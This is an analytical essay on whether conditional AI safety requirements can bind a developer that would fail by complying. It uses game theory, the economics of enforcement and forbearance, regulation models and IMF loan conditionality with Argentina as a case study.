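# Can conditional safety requirements bind an AI developer whose survival depends on breaking them?

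## What a conditional requirement is, and what it means for one to bind

A conditional safety requirement is a duty that applies to an AI developer, or becomes stricter, when a stated event occurs or the developer's system reaches a stated stage. For example, one requirement might let a developer release a new model only if the model's safeguards against misuse for chemical or biological weapons pass an outside team's test. The event or measurement that brings the duty into force is its trigger, and in this example the trigger is the developer's decision to release. Since 2023, companies and governments have written or proposed many such requirements, chiefly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

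The requirement is easy to keep while models pass the test. But suppose a model fails, repairing the safeguards will take six months, and the developer has money for only four. Everyone accepted the requirement when it looked easy to keep, but keeping it now may end the company. Whether it can still govern the developer's conduct depends on two promises. The developer promises to hold the model back if it fails the test, and the regulator promises to act if the developer releases it anyway, for example by blocking the release or imposing a fine.

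The promise to comply and the promise to punish violations can each fail while the other holds. A developer might hold back a model because its board or staff insist, even if nobody would punish the release. Another might defy a regulator who fully intends to act, because it would rather face a penalty next year than go bankrupt this summer. But the promises are connected, since a company that expects to be forgiven has less reason to comply.

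### Credible commitment and time inconsistency

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that its maker will still have reason to carry out when the time comes, or will be unable to escape. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) examined threats that would hurt both sides if carried out. The person making such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, and gains only if others believe him. Schelling concluded that such a threat works only if the threatener can arrange or display his incentives to show that he would have reason to carry it out after the event.

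In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) illustrates this with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. Nobody would believe him if he just announced that he would go no higher, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse it. Schelling also noted that the seller could get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A regulator with authority to excuse a breach is in much the same position as that third party, and a developer in trouble will ask to be excused.

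Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying out a threat. Once the forbidden act has happened, both parties would rather avoid the punishment, and vague terms help them avoid it. A rule that safeguards must be "adequate" leaves more room for judgement than a fixed pass mark, although the mark may be set in the wrong place. He also thought that small threats were easier to believe than large ones. Ending foreign aid to a country can be so painful for both donor and recipient that the recipient does not take the threat seriously, but a donor will plausibly make a small cut for each small misuse of funds.

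A conditional requirement can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government with good aims and sound information can undermine its own aims by choosing the best action at each moment. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and says that it will not pay for flood defences. But if houses are built there, defending them is better than letting them flood. People know this, so they build.

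Suppose living on the plain is worth $5 million to the owners, defences would cost the public $10 million, and an undefended flood would destroy $30 million of property. Once the houses are built, a sensible government spends $10 million to save $30 million. The owners foresee this and build, which leaves society $5 million worse off than if nobody had built. If the government had been unable to change its mind, the owners would have stayed away and nobody would have lost anything.

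Kydland and Prescott stated the general case for two periods. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for people's choices in each period, π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies, and *S* for the social result. People choose *x*₁ with an eye to the policy they expect later, so *x*₁ depends on π₂, and *x*₂ depends on *x*₁ and on both policies. A government that waits until the second period takes *x*₁ as fixed and chooses π₂ so that

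∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan from the standpoint of the first period has one more term on the left:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier. Unless it is zero, the plan that was best in advance is no longer best for the planner when the time comes to carry it out, which is called time inconsistency. Even a later official who weighs the whole future correctly may go wrong, because nothing makes him count the decisions people have already made because they expected him to be lenient.

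A regulator who has promised to block an unsafe model can face the same problem as Kydland and Prescott's government did with houses on the flood plain. By the time the model fails its test, the developer may have raised money, signed customers and leased data centres around the release date, and blocking the model would hurt everyone involved in those deals. But levees, though they cost money, do make the houses safe, whereas excusing a failed test leaves the danger in place. A regulator who trusts the test therefore has a better reason to stand firm than Kydland and Prescott's government had. A regulator who doubts it must weigh a certain, visible loss against a harm that may never happen, and will find it easier to give way.

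### When the check comes, and who can undo it

The timing of the check changes how much the regulator has to do. Some conditions require the developer to meet the standard before it receives what it wants, such as permission, money or access to a market, while others grant the benefit first and leave the regulator to check afterwards. If nobody acts, a model that needs approval first stays unreleased, but one that is checked later stays on the market, and the regulator has to contest its release to remove it. Schelling argued that a good commitment leaves the other side with the final opportunity to avert a bad outcome, which he called the "last clear chance", a phrase from accident law. A check in advance leaves that chance with the developer. A check afterwards may also come too late, because a developer cannot call back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once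 it has published them.

Two American proposals from 2026 show the contrast, though neither is law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would require companies to get government authorization to develop certain advanced models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft under which only the Department of Commerce could move to stop a model, and the department would first have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

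Some tests are required before release but leave the developer free to go ahead anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework for this. The framework would require developers to have their models evaluated before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it after a deadline even if the evaluation was unfinished. How much the requirement constrained developers would depend on how many staff and tools CAISI had.

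Conditions also differ in who can relax them. A company policy is a promise that the developer writes and can rewrite. A statute is harder to change because that takes a legislature, but officials decide how vigorously to enforce it. An agency grants a licence or approval on stated terms and usually keeps the power to grant a waiver, which is formal permission to continue despite a missed condition. A developer accepts the terms of a settlement to end a dispute with a public authority or to get the authority to drop an objection, and changing those terms generally takes the consent of the authority or a court.

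In *United States*, a survey of the emerging American AI rules, the lawyer Tam finds mostly voluntary measures at the federal level, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and firmer duties in some states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These are legal duties, but a developer can meet them without delaying a model.

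### If-then commitments

AI companies began to publish policies built on conditions in late 2023. The following year, Holden Karnofsky described their general form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. He called them "if-then commitments", a term from an earlier paper. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. Karnofsky had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it, so he wrote as an advocate, but he was candid about its limits.

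His worked example is a fuller version of the weapons test above. The dangerous capability, which he called a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively so that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. His notes suggest this might mean a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer of a model with this ability may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

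A "red team", perhaps from outside the company, checks the safeguards by trying to break them, and certifies them only if it fails. Checking for the capability is more awkward, because the decisive experiment would involve making weapons. Testers use easier substitutes, and Karnofsky proposed a buffer, so that the duty begins when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The buffer allows for error in the tests, but it also makes the trigger a matter of judgement, and Schelling would expect that to cause trouble.

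Karnofsky saw conditional requirements as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive, because the doubters can sign believing they are agreeing to little more than some testing. This makes signatures easier to get, and sixteen companies had by then announced that they would write frameworks in this spirit. But a doubter's signature is weak evidence of what they will do if the capabilities do arrive.

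He wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that success would probably require outside auditors and regulation, which he thought might become possible in about two years. In the meantime, he suggested, companies could include an escape clause that released them if a rival that ignored such commitments came close to building more capable models. He worried that partial compliance could hand the lead to the least careful developer. That worry is fair, but a company also has the most to lose by waiting when a careless rival is close, so the clause releases it in one of the situations where the promise would have mattered most.

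By late November 2026, the mandatory federal proposals in Tam's survey had not become law. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation centred on conditional requirements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further and let the government block models that fail independent testing.

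### Three meanings of survival

A survival-dependent developer is one that would probably fail, or lose its independence, if it kept the condition. A developer that would only give up a large commercial opportunity is not survival-dependent. "Survival" here covers several losses.

The simplest case in which a developer's survival depends on breaking a requirement is when complying would make it run out of cash. A developer that has $2 billion and spends $500 million a month more than it earns will run out in four months, so a six-month delay would put it out of business unless someone lends it money or invests.

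A developer may instead lose the funding or market position on which its future cash depends. With $6 billion, the same company could operate for a year, which is longer than the delay. But if a rival released a better model in the second month, customers left and investors declined the next round, the delay would still cause the company to fail later. A regulator can check a cash balance in the accounts, but a claim about lost position rests on a forecast of what rivals, customers and investors will do, and the developer has a strong incentive to make that forecast bleak.

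The last is loss of independence through a sale. A larger firm buys the developer, the staff and models carry on, and the shareholders may do well. The founders may still see this as the end of the company, and they decide whether to keep the condition. A regulator need not share their view, and might even welcome a buyer that can afford to wait.

A requirement is easier to enforce when complying with it only lowers profit. Suppose the same six months would cost a healthy developer $300 million and nothing else, and the regulator would catch a breach half the time. Any penalty above $600 million makes waiting cheaper on average, and a company worth $20 billion can pay a penalty of that size. Such a company also expects to deal with the same regulator and customers for years. Schelling noted that people can stake their reputation on a threat only if that reputation will matter in later dealings,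 and the same holds for a promise to comply. A developer that expects to close has no later dealings to protect, and it may be like Schelling's contractor who has no assets to pay damages and so cannot make a convincing promise.

### What "bind" means

A condition binds if it changes what the developer does when the developer would benefit from breaking it. Legal force is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, since officials may leave a statute unenforced and a company may keep an expensive promise that no court would uphold. If the safeguards were ready anyway and the model passes on schedule, the developer gave up nothing to meet the condition, so it remains unknown whether the condition would bind. A condition that the developer rewrites shortly before it would apply has not bound. A condition can also bind partially, as when a developer waits two of the required six months or releases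 the model to fewer customers.

Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented this as the company's own decision. Unless an earlier commitment required it, this costly delay is evidence of what Anthropic was willing to do that autumn, but little evidence of what a condition could have made it do.

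A conditional requirement may have some of its effect before it is triggered. Karnofsky quoted Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have the next level of safeguards ready in time. If the policy caused that hiring, it changed the company's behaviour and made it spend money, though the only evidence is the company's own account. The effect of a successful threat is even harder to observe. Schelling pointed out that the more certain a threat is to be carried out, the less often anyone has to carry it out, so developers may fear a regulator that has never blocked a model, or they may ignore it. The informative cases are those in which the requirement had been triggered, complying would have been expensive, and there is some evidence of what the developer would have done without the requirement.

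## When fines stop deterring, and when regulators do not enforce

A penalty of just over $600 million would make a healthy developer wait six months. That figure assumes the company would survive whether it waited or paid the penalty. A small model shows what happens when the company might not survive the wait.

### The compliance inequality

Suppose a developer's model has just failed a required safety test. The company will be worth V to its owners if it survives the next year, and nothing otherwise. It survives with probability c if it complies by holding the model back, and with probability b if it breaches the requirement by releasing the model. The regulator fines a breach with probability p. The fine is F, but the regulator can collect it only if the company survives, and can never collect more than V.

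On average, complying is worth cV to the owners. Breaking the condition is worth b × (V − p × min(F, V)), where min(F, V) means the smaller of the two. The developer complies only if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Dividing both by b and rearranging gives

p × min(F, V) ≥ V(1 − c/b).

The left side is the fine that a surviving company should expect after a breach, and the right side is the part of its value that it would not have without the breach.

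Let V be 100. Suppose first that the developer is healthy, with a 90 percent chance of surviving if it complies and a 95 percent chance if it does not. The right side is then about 5.3, so a regulator who punishes half of all breaches needs a fine of about 10.6, which the developer can easily pay.

If complying leaves only a 20 percent chance of survival and breaking the condition leaves 80 percent, the expected fine must reach 75 to deter a breach. A fine cannot take more than 100, so no fine is enough if p is below 0.75. If p is 0.5, even a fine that takes the whole company leaves the breach worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the owners, while complying is worth 20.

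At the largest possible fine, where F equals V, the inequality reduces to p ≥ 1 − c/b, which does not depend on the company's value. A developer worth $500 billion is no easier to deter than one worth $500 million if the two face the same odds. AI laws commonly cap fines, which makes deterrence harder still. With a cap of 10, the regulator would have to punish more than half of all breaches to deter even the healthy developer.

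The reasoning about p and F comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. He argued that offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different gains and losses. Police and courts are expensive, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. So if offenders are risk-neutral, the state can save money by catching very few of them and punishing them very heavily.

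Raising the fine F can make up for a lower probability of punishment p when the developer is healthy, since a fine of 53 imposed on one breach in ten deters it as well as a fine of 5.3 imposed on every breach. This fails with the desperate developer because the fine reaches its ceiling while p is still high. Becker also noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe, in which case raising F lowers p.

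The model assumes the owners are risk-neutral, but some founders surely are not. Becker argues that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size. Hiring more inspectors would therefore deter a developer run by such people more effectively than raising fines.

### Limited assets and desperate gambles

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), the best fine for an offence that the state always detects equals the harm done. People then offend only when they gain more than others lose. But if the offender's assets are worth less than the harm, the best the state can do is take everything, and too many people will still offend. For simplicity, the paper assumes that offenders cannot use the gain from the offence to pay the fine. This assumption does not fit a developer whose survival depends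 on breaking a safety condition, because in three out of four futures where it survives to pay the fine, it survives because it broke the condition.

Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they own less than a court could order them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000. Judgment-proof parties take too little care. They also take up activities they should avoid, as when an electric utility worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

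Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, while under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose an accident would do 100 of harm, and precautions costing 4 cut its probability from 10 to 5 percent. Under strict liability, the precautions save a firm with assets of 50 only 2.5 in expected liability, so it skips them. Under negligence, the precautions remove its expected liability of 5, so it takes them. A conditional requirement resembles the negligence rule, because a developer that meets the condition avoids the fine. But if the firm's assets fall below 40, it skips the precautions under either rule.

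Unlike Shavell's injurers, the desperate developer may be able to pay the fine in full. It still breaks the condition, because complying would probably have put it out of business. A regulator who checked only whether the company could afford the fine would miss this.

Shavell went through several remedies, and each has a weakness:

- Compulsory liability insurance makes a firm pay for the risk through its premiums. If the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, though, a fully insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one that could lose all it has.
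- A minimum level of assets keeps poor firms out, including some that could pay for the harm they should be expected to cause. His example is a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000. A rule demanding assets of $2 million would shut out some owners who could pay the smaller sum.
- Making other parties liable, such as a parent company, helps if they have money and can control what the firm does.
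- Prison can frighten people whose firms have nothing left to lose, but it is costly for society to impose.
- Safety rules that a firm must satisfy before it may operate do not depend on its wealth, but they are only as good as the regulator's knowledge of what to require.

A bond is money that the firm sets aside in advance and forfeits if it breaches a requirement. It solves part of the problem because the regulator can collect the money even if the firm fails.

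A firm that is likely to fail anyway may take a large risk because others would bear most of the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a company has 50 in cash and owes 100. If it closes today, its lenders get 50 and its owners get nothing. It could instead put the cash into a project that has a 20 percent chance of paying 160 and otherwise pays nothing. The project loses money on average, since it costs 50 and has an expected return of 32. But the owners' expected return rises from nothing to 12, which is 20 percent of the 60 left after paying the debt, while the lenders' falls from 50 to 20.

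Cambridge Judge Business School's *Gambling for redemption or ripoff* points out that such a gamble can benefit creditors who would have got little from a bankruptcy. An unsafe release is harder to defend in this way, because the people it endangers never lent the company anything and most of them gain little if the company survives.

There is also good evidence that firms in trouble often do not gamble. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, found that financially distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 made themselves safer by slowing their lending, issuing shares, cutting dividends and lowering deposit rates. The banks reduced their borrowing to a similar extent in both periods, although the regulations differed greatly, which suggests that something besides formal rules made managers cautious.

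This should reduce confidence that a desperate developer will break a condition just because doing so is in its owners' financial interest. Managers have their own careers and reputations to protect, and they may not act as the owners would want. But the banks had ways of becoming safer that also helped them survive. If a developer's only safe choice is to wait while its money runs out, caution makes it less likely to survive.

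### Why the regulator may not enforce

So far p has been a fixed number, as if breaches were punished by a machine. In practice officials decide after the breach whether to act, and they too compare costs. Suppose the desperate developer has released its model, and only a penalty that closes the company would be large enough to matter. The regulator puts the harm from leaving the model on the market at 10. Letting the breach pass would also cost 15 in credibility with other developers. Closing the company would cost the public 40 in lost jobs, stranded customers and unpaid lenders. The regulator enforces only if

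harm tolerated + credibility lost > cost of closing the firm,

and 10 + 15 is less than 40, so it does nothing. A decision not to enforce a broken condition is called forbearance. A developer that can do the same sum before the release will treat p as zero, whatever penalty the law provides, and will compare 80 from breaking the condition with 20 from complying.

The healthy developer cannot count on the regulator to hold back, because a fine of 10.6 would not close the company and would do the public little harm. Schelling's observation that small threats are easier to believe holds here, but it does not help with the desperate developer. Suppose the regulator would certainly fine that developer 50, because the company could survive it. Breaking the condition would still be worth 40, twice as much as complying. Any fine large enough to deter the desperate developer is one the regulator would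 rather not impose.

Real developers do not know exactly how officials will judge the harm. With these numbers, the regulator would close the company if it judged the harm to be above 25. If the developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance of that, p is 0.4, well below the required 0.75.

The other two quantities can also change. A regulator that gives way loses more credibility when many developers are watching, and less once it has a record of giving way. The harm from closing the company grows as hospitals, banks and government departments come to rely on its models. A developer therefore has a reason, beyond the usual commercial ones, to become hard to replace before it fails a test.

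### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a similar problem in socialist economies. State-owned firms that lost money rarely closed, because the state rescued them with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. These firms could expect to spend more than they earned without having to shrink or shut down, which Kornai called a soft budget constraint. The rescues cost the state money, and managers who expected them had less reason to control costs.

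Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later explained how this can happen even when the lender cares only about profit. Suppose a bank lends 10 to a project without knowing whether it is a quick, good one or a slow, poor one. The project turns out to be slow and needs another 10 to finish, after which it will repay 14 in all. The first 10 is already spent, so the bank lends another 10 to get 14 back. It loses 6 overall, which is better than losing 10. But the borrower gains only if the project is finished, so it would never have applied for the first loan if it had known the bank would refuse the second.

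They argued that splitting credit among many lenders could harden the constraint. If the first lender must share the gains from a rescue with a second lender, it has less reason to look after the project. The rescue then becomes less profitable, and the lender's refusal to rescue the project becomes believable. However, some good projects that take a long time also go unfunded.

A waiver rescues an AI developer as the second loan rescues a borrower. It may be even harder to refuse, because it uses no one's money and the people it endangers may not know they are at risk. Dewatripont and Maskin's argument suggests requiring several bodies to agree before a breach is excused. That would make waivers rarer, but also slower and harder to get when a developer deserved one.

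### Tying the regulator's hands

Kydland and Prescott preferred rules to discretion for this kind of problem. If a statute required the regulator to close the company after a breach, the comparison of 25 with 40 would not arise. If the regulator were likely enough to detect a breach, the developer would comply and the regulator would not have to close it. American law takes a version of this approach to banks whose capital falls too low.

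But on the numbers above, the public may be better off if the desperate developer does not comply. Complying raises its chance of failure from 20 to 80 percent. If a failure does the public a harm of 40, whatever its cause, complying adds 24 in harm on average and prevents only 10. A legislature that looked at this developer alone would be right to let it off.

The case for a firm rule therefore depends on how it changes developers' behavior before the test. A developer that is sure of enforcement has reason to hold more cash, start work on safeguards earlier and avoid promising customers a release date. Suppose these preparations raise its chance of surviving a delay from 20 to 70 percent. The public's average loss from the extra failures is then 4, less than the harm of 10, and the expected fine needed to secure compliance falls from 75 to 12.5. Forbearance removes that reason to prepare,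 so it helps produce the desperate companies that then need forbearance. I find this the strongest argument for requiring the regulator to enforce, though it is weaker for a young company that cannot raise a reserve at any price.

The main objection is that the trigger may be wrong. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who can only send a system questions and examine a limited sample of answers. A system that fails on one sample may pass on another. The paper proves that this regulator can design licences that make every rule-breaking provider lose money by entering the market, and let every compliant provider profit, only if any mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rules.

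An ordinary checklist can violate that condition. Suppose a system must refuse more than 70 percent of dangerous requests in chemistry and in biology. One model refuses 90 percent in chemistry and 55 percent in biology, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 72.5 percent in both subjects and pass, without improving either model. The regulator can prevent this with a stricter standard, but will then turn away some providers that deserve to enter. Singh and colleagues also assume that providers stay out when they expect to lose money, which is doubtful for a company gambling to survive.

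An automatic penalty attached to a test like this will sometimes close a company over a safe model and sometimes miss a dangerous one. It may also fail to remove discretion if officials still control the measurement. Officials who dread the consequence of finding a breach can interpret the test more generously, much as Becker's juries might decline to convict.

### What other developers change

A developer's chance of surviving a delay depends partly on its rivals. It may lose customers and investors to them if it waits alone, but it will lose fewer if everyone has to wait. Suppose a rule that binds all developers raises c from 20 to 60 percent while b stays at 80 percent. The expected fine needed for compliance then drops from 75 to 25.

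This overstates the benefit a little, because breaking the condition is also more rewarding when everyone else keeps it. If a company that released alone would have a 90 percent chance of surviving, the expected fine has to be about 33, which is still less than half of 75. The gain disappears if an important rival is outside the regulator's reach, or if developers expect the regulator to forgive the others. A common rule also does less for a developer that is running out of cash regardless of what its rivals do.

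Rules can also change how companies divide the work of making a shared system safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety. The developer raises safety from zero to x at a cost of x², and the specialist raises it from x to y at a cost of (y − x)². If they share revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

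Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can choose to invest nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a very small profit. Safety falls slightly, to 0.49, and the developer's profit rises to about 0.25. Laufer and colleagues showed that some weak requirement on the specialist alone has this effect whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

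A stronger requirement on both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. A promise from the specialist would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75, where it would earn 0.31 and the developer only 0.13. The rule makes the specialist's promise believable, and both companies would be willing to pay for that. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some firms call for regulation.

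"Weak" here means a low standard, not an unenforced one. Companies in the model either meet the requirement or leave the market, so the model doesn't cover cheating. But its numbers imply that the specialist would gain about 0.06 by stopping at 0.75, so the expected fine must be at least that large to deter it. If the specialist expects the regulator not to enforce the rule, the developer is worse off than with no rule at all. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer systems and counts no harm to anyone else. Both assumptions make it easier for regulation to benefit the companies.

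*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. Taking safety precautions costs money each round and limits a developer to speed 1, while skipping them is free and lets it move faster, at speed 1.5 in most of the paper's examples. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Over time, developers in a population of 100 tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

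In the model, when skipping precautions lets developers work 1.5 times as fast, they end up skipping them unless the probability of disaster is above about 78 percent. Between about 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more if they all took precautions, but competition leads them not to. Below about 33 percent, speed is the better choice for everyone in the model, so punishing all unsafe work in that range would be over-regulation.

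Han and colleagues then let developers make a safety agreement before the race. It took effect only if both sides joined, and only those who joined and then cheated faced a sanction. This reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range without holding developers back when risk was low. Some developers joined and cheated when the sanction was weak relative to what a rival lost by imposing it.

The agreement works because careful developers take precautions only when their rival has also joined, so a developer that refuses to join gets no head start over a careful one. Karnofsky's escape clause for companies with careless rivals follows the same logic. In the model, the escape helps sustain the agreement by removing the reward for staying out. But it does this by letting both sides race without precautions, and people outside the race might reasonably object.

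The model leaves out the public's losses. A disaster destroys only the careless winner's gains, which is how a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the model included harm to the public, precautions would be worth requiring at a much lower risk of disaster, and the freedom to stay out of the agreement would look far less attractive.

The sanction also differs from a fine because it slows the cheat down. In the stronger version it does so by 1, so a developer moving at 1.5 drops to 0.5 and falls behind a careful rival. In the compliance inequality, this lowers b, the chance of surviving by breaking the condition. If b falls to c or below, the right side is zero or negative and the developer has no reason to cheat, even if the fine is zero. A regulator that can halt a release could have a similar effect on a company too desperate to fear a fine, provided it acted before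 the company had collected the benefit. When rivals do the punishing in the model, some developers keep the agreement but never punish a cheat, because punishing would slow them down too. Han and colleagues assume that an institution responsible for punishment always acts, so their result does not show that a regulator facing a cost of 40 would do so.

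## IMF loans: conditions on governments that cannot afford to meet them

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and debts. It attaches conditions to its loans, and a government that misses one may lose the rest of the money when few others will lend to it. The IMF also has a reason to keep lending, because a borrower that collapses may not repay what it already owes. For decades, the IMF has had to decide whether to enforce its conditions in such cases, and a regulator would face a similar choice with a desperate AI developer.

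### How a programme works

Suppose a government wants to borrow $4 billion in eight instalments. It negotiates a plan with IMF staff, sets it out in a letter of intent and submits it to the Executive Board, where representatives of the member countries decide whether to lend. According to the IMF's account of conditionality, the government may have to complete certain steps, called prior actions, before the Board approves the loan or a later instalment. It might have to pay off overdue foreign debts, for example, or raise a tax.

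Once the first $500 million arrives, the government has to meet quantitative performance criteria. These are numerical targets for things it is supposed to control, such as a ceiling on its borrowing from the central bank. Where the figures are very uncertain, the IMF may use looser "indicative targets" instead. The government also promises reforms that are hard to express as a number, such as reorganizing a state-owned company, and the IMF tracks these through structural benchmarks.

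The Board reviews the programme periodically. If the government has met the performance criteria, it normally gets the next $500 million. If it has missed one, the money stops unless the Board grants a waiver. The Board may grant one if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, perhaps because the miss was small or temporary, or because the government is already correcting it. A missed benchmark or indicative target needs no waiver, but the Board considers it when assessing the programme as a whole.

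If a government misses a binding condition and gets no waiver, the programme is interrupted. The interruption is temporary if the government and the IMF agree on how to resume it, and otherwise permanent (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*).

Each instalment therefore works like a release that a developer must get approved first. If the IMF's Board does nothing, the government does not get paid, which ought to make enforcement easy.

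### Argentina's reserves target

Argentina's previous IMF loan was worth $44 billion. Argentina requested waivers at the reviews of December 2022 and April 2023, according to the IMF's list of its documents on the country. In April 2025 Argentina and the IMF agreed a new loan of $20 billion over 48 months. It was their 23rd deal, partly meant to roll over the previous one, according to Reuters' *Argentina reaches IMF staff deal, opening door to $1 billion* (2026). A key condition was that Argentina rebuild its net international reserves, roughly the foreign currency its central bank holds minus what it will soon have to pay out.

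Argentina missed its first reserves target. The IMF's staff report for the first review, *Argentina* (2025), covered requests for a waiver, a new payment schedule and modified performance criteria. The Board completed the review on 31 July 2025, which released about $2 billion (IMF, 2025). The Board also lowered the reserves targets through 2026, Reuters reports.

Argentina then missed the target for the end of December 2025. The government asked for another waiver and for changes to the June 2026 targets to account for the shortfall, according to the IMF's next staff report (2026). The Board approved the review and the waivers in May 2026 and released another $1 billion, as reported by the Buenos Aires Times (*IMF clears Argentina's latest review, frees US$1 billion in funds*, 2026).

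Morales (2026), in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*, reports that the target for the 2026 primary surplus, the government's surplus before interest payments, also fell, from 2.2 to 1.4 percent of national output. IMF staff and the government agreed on the third review in late October, but by early December the Board had not yet voted on it. La Nación, in *El directorio del FMI tratará a mediados de mes la tercera revisión*, expected the Board to meet in mid-December to release $900 million.

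The reserves target set a specific amount and a deadline, the kind of precise trigger that Schelling recommended. But the Board could still use its judgement to grant waivers, and it did so for both misses.

The Board may have judged correctly. Argentina's central bank bought about $16 billion in 2026, according to The Rio Times' *IMF Nears US$900 Million Payout to Argentina* (2026). Its reserves exceeded the end-June target by about $4 billion, according to El Día's *El Fondo discutirá la tercera revisión de metas*. That target had been adjusted, so exceeding it is weaker evidence than meeting the original would have been. Argentina also needed dollars to pay its debts and might have bought many of them without any IMF condition.

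After the May instalment, the IMF had little left to withhold. MercoPress (2026) reports that Argentina had received roughly $15 billion of the programme's $20 billion only thirteen months into its four-year term. About $12 billion of this came before the first review. Argentina also owed the IMF more than $57 billion, or 34.5 percent of all the IMF's outstanding loans.

Suppose that refusing the $1 billion instalment would have raised the chance of an Argentine default by 2 percentage points, and that a default would have wiped out everything Argentina owed. Refusing would then have added about $1.14 billion to the IMF's expected losses, so paying would have cost less even if the IMF was sure it would never get the new money back. A real default might only delay repayment, but that would reduce the losses from both refusing and paying. The calculation leaves out the effect on other borrowers,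 which is the IMF's main reason to refuse.

Argentina also sends some of the new money back to the IMF quickly. It was due to pay the IMF about $332 million on 24 December 2026 and $873 million on 1 February 2027, according to La Nación. Together, these payments exceed the $900 million instalment.

### How often programmes break down

The IMF's public database of loan conditions, MONA, shows that between 1992 and 2014 borrowers met on average about 62 percent of "hard" conditions, those formally tied to the money, and 36 percent of "soft" ones. The gap suggests that the threat of losing an instalment has some effect, although it may also arise because governments find a numerical target easier to meet than a civil service reform. The true rates are probably lower, because the database covers only conditions that the Board reviewed and so omits much of what governments failed to do in programmes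 that collapsed.

Reinsberg and colleagues built a larger record from the IMF's loan documents, covering 763 programmes between 1980 and 2015. Of these, 512, or about two-thirds, were suspended over compliance problems. The IMF and the borrower later revived 221 of them, and the other 291 never resumed. Since a waiver can prevent a suspension, governments must have missed binding conditions in more than 512 programmes.

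These figures suggest that the IMF does sometimes enforce its conditions. It stops paying quite often, perhaps partly because an interruption is a fairly small punishment that it can reverse within months. A regulator that closes a company cannot reopen it when its accounts improve. However, the IMF's borrowers kept coming back. They averaged six programmes each over the period, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had thirteen each. Only a tenth of programmes went to first-time borrowers.

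Reinsberg and colleagues argue that interruptions help cause these returns, through what they call a dependency trap. Investors treat an IMF programme as a seal of approval for a government's policies, so they take an interruption as a bad sign and charge the government more to borrow. When borrowing from markets becomes too expensive, the government goes back to the IMF, whose staff respond to its weak economy with more conditions.

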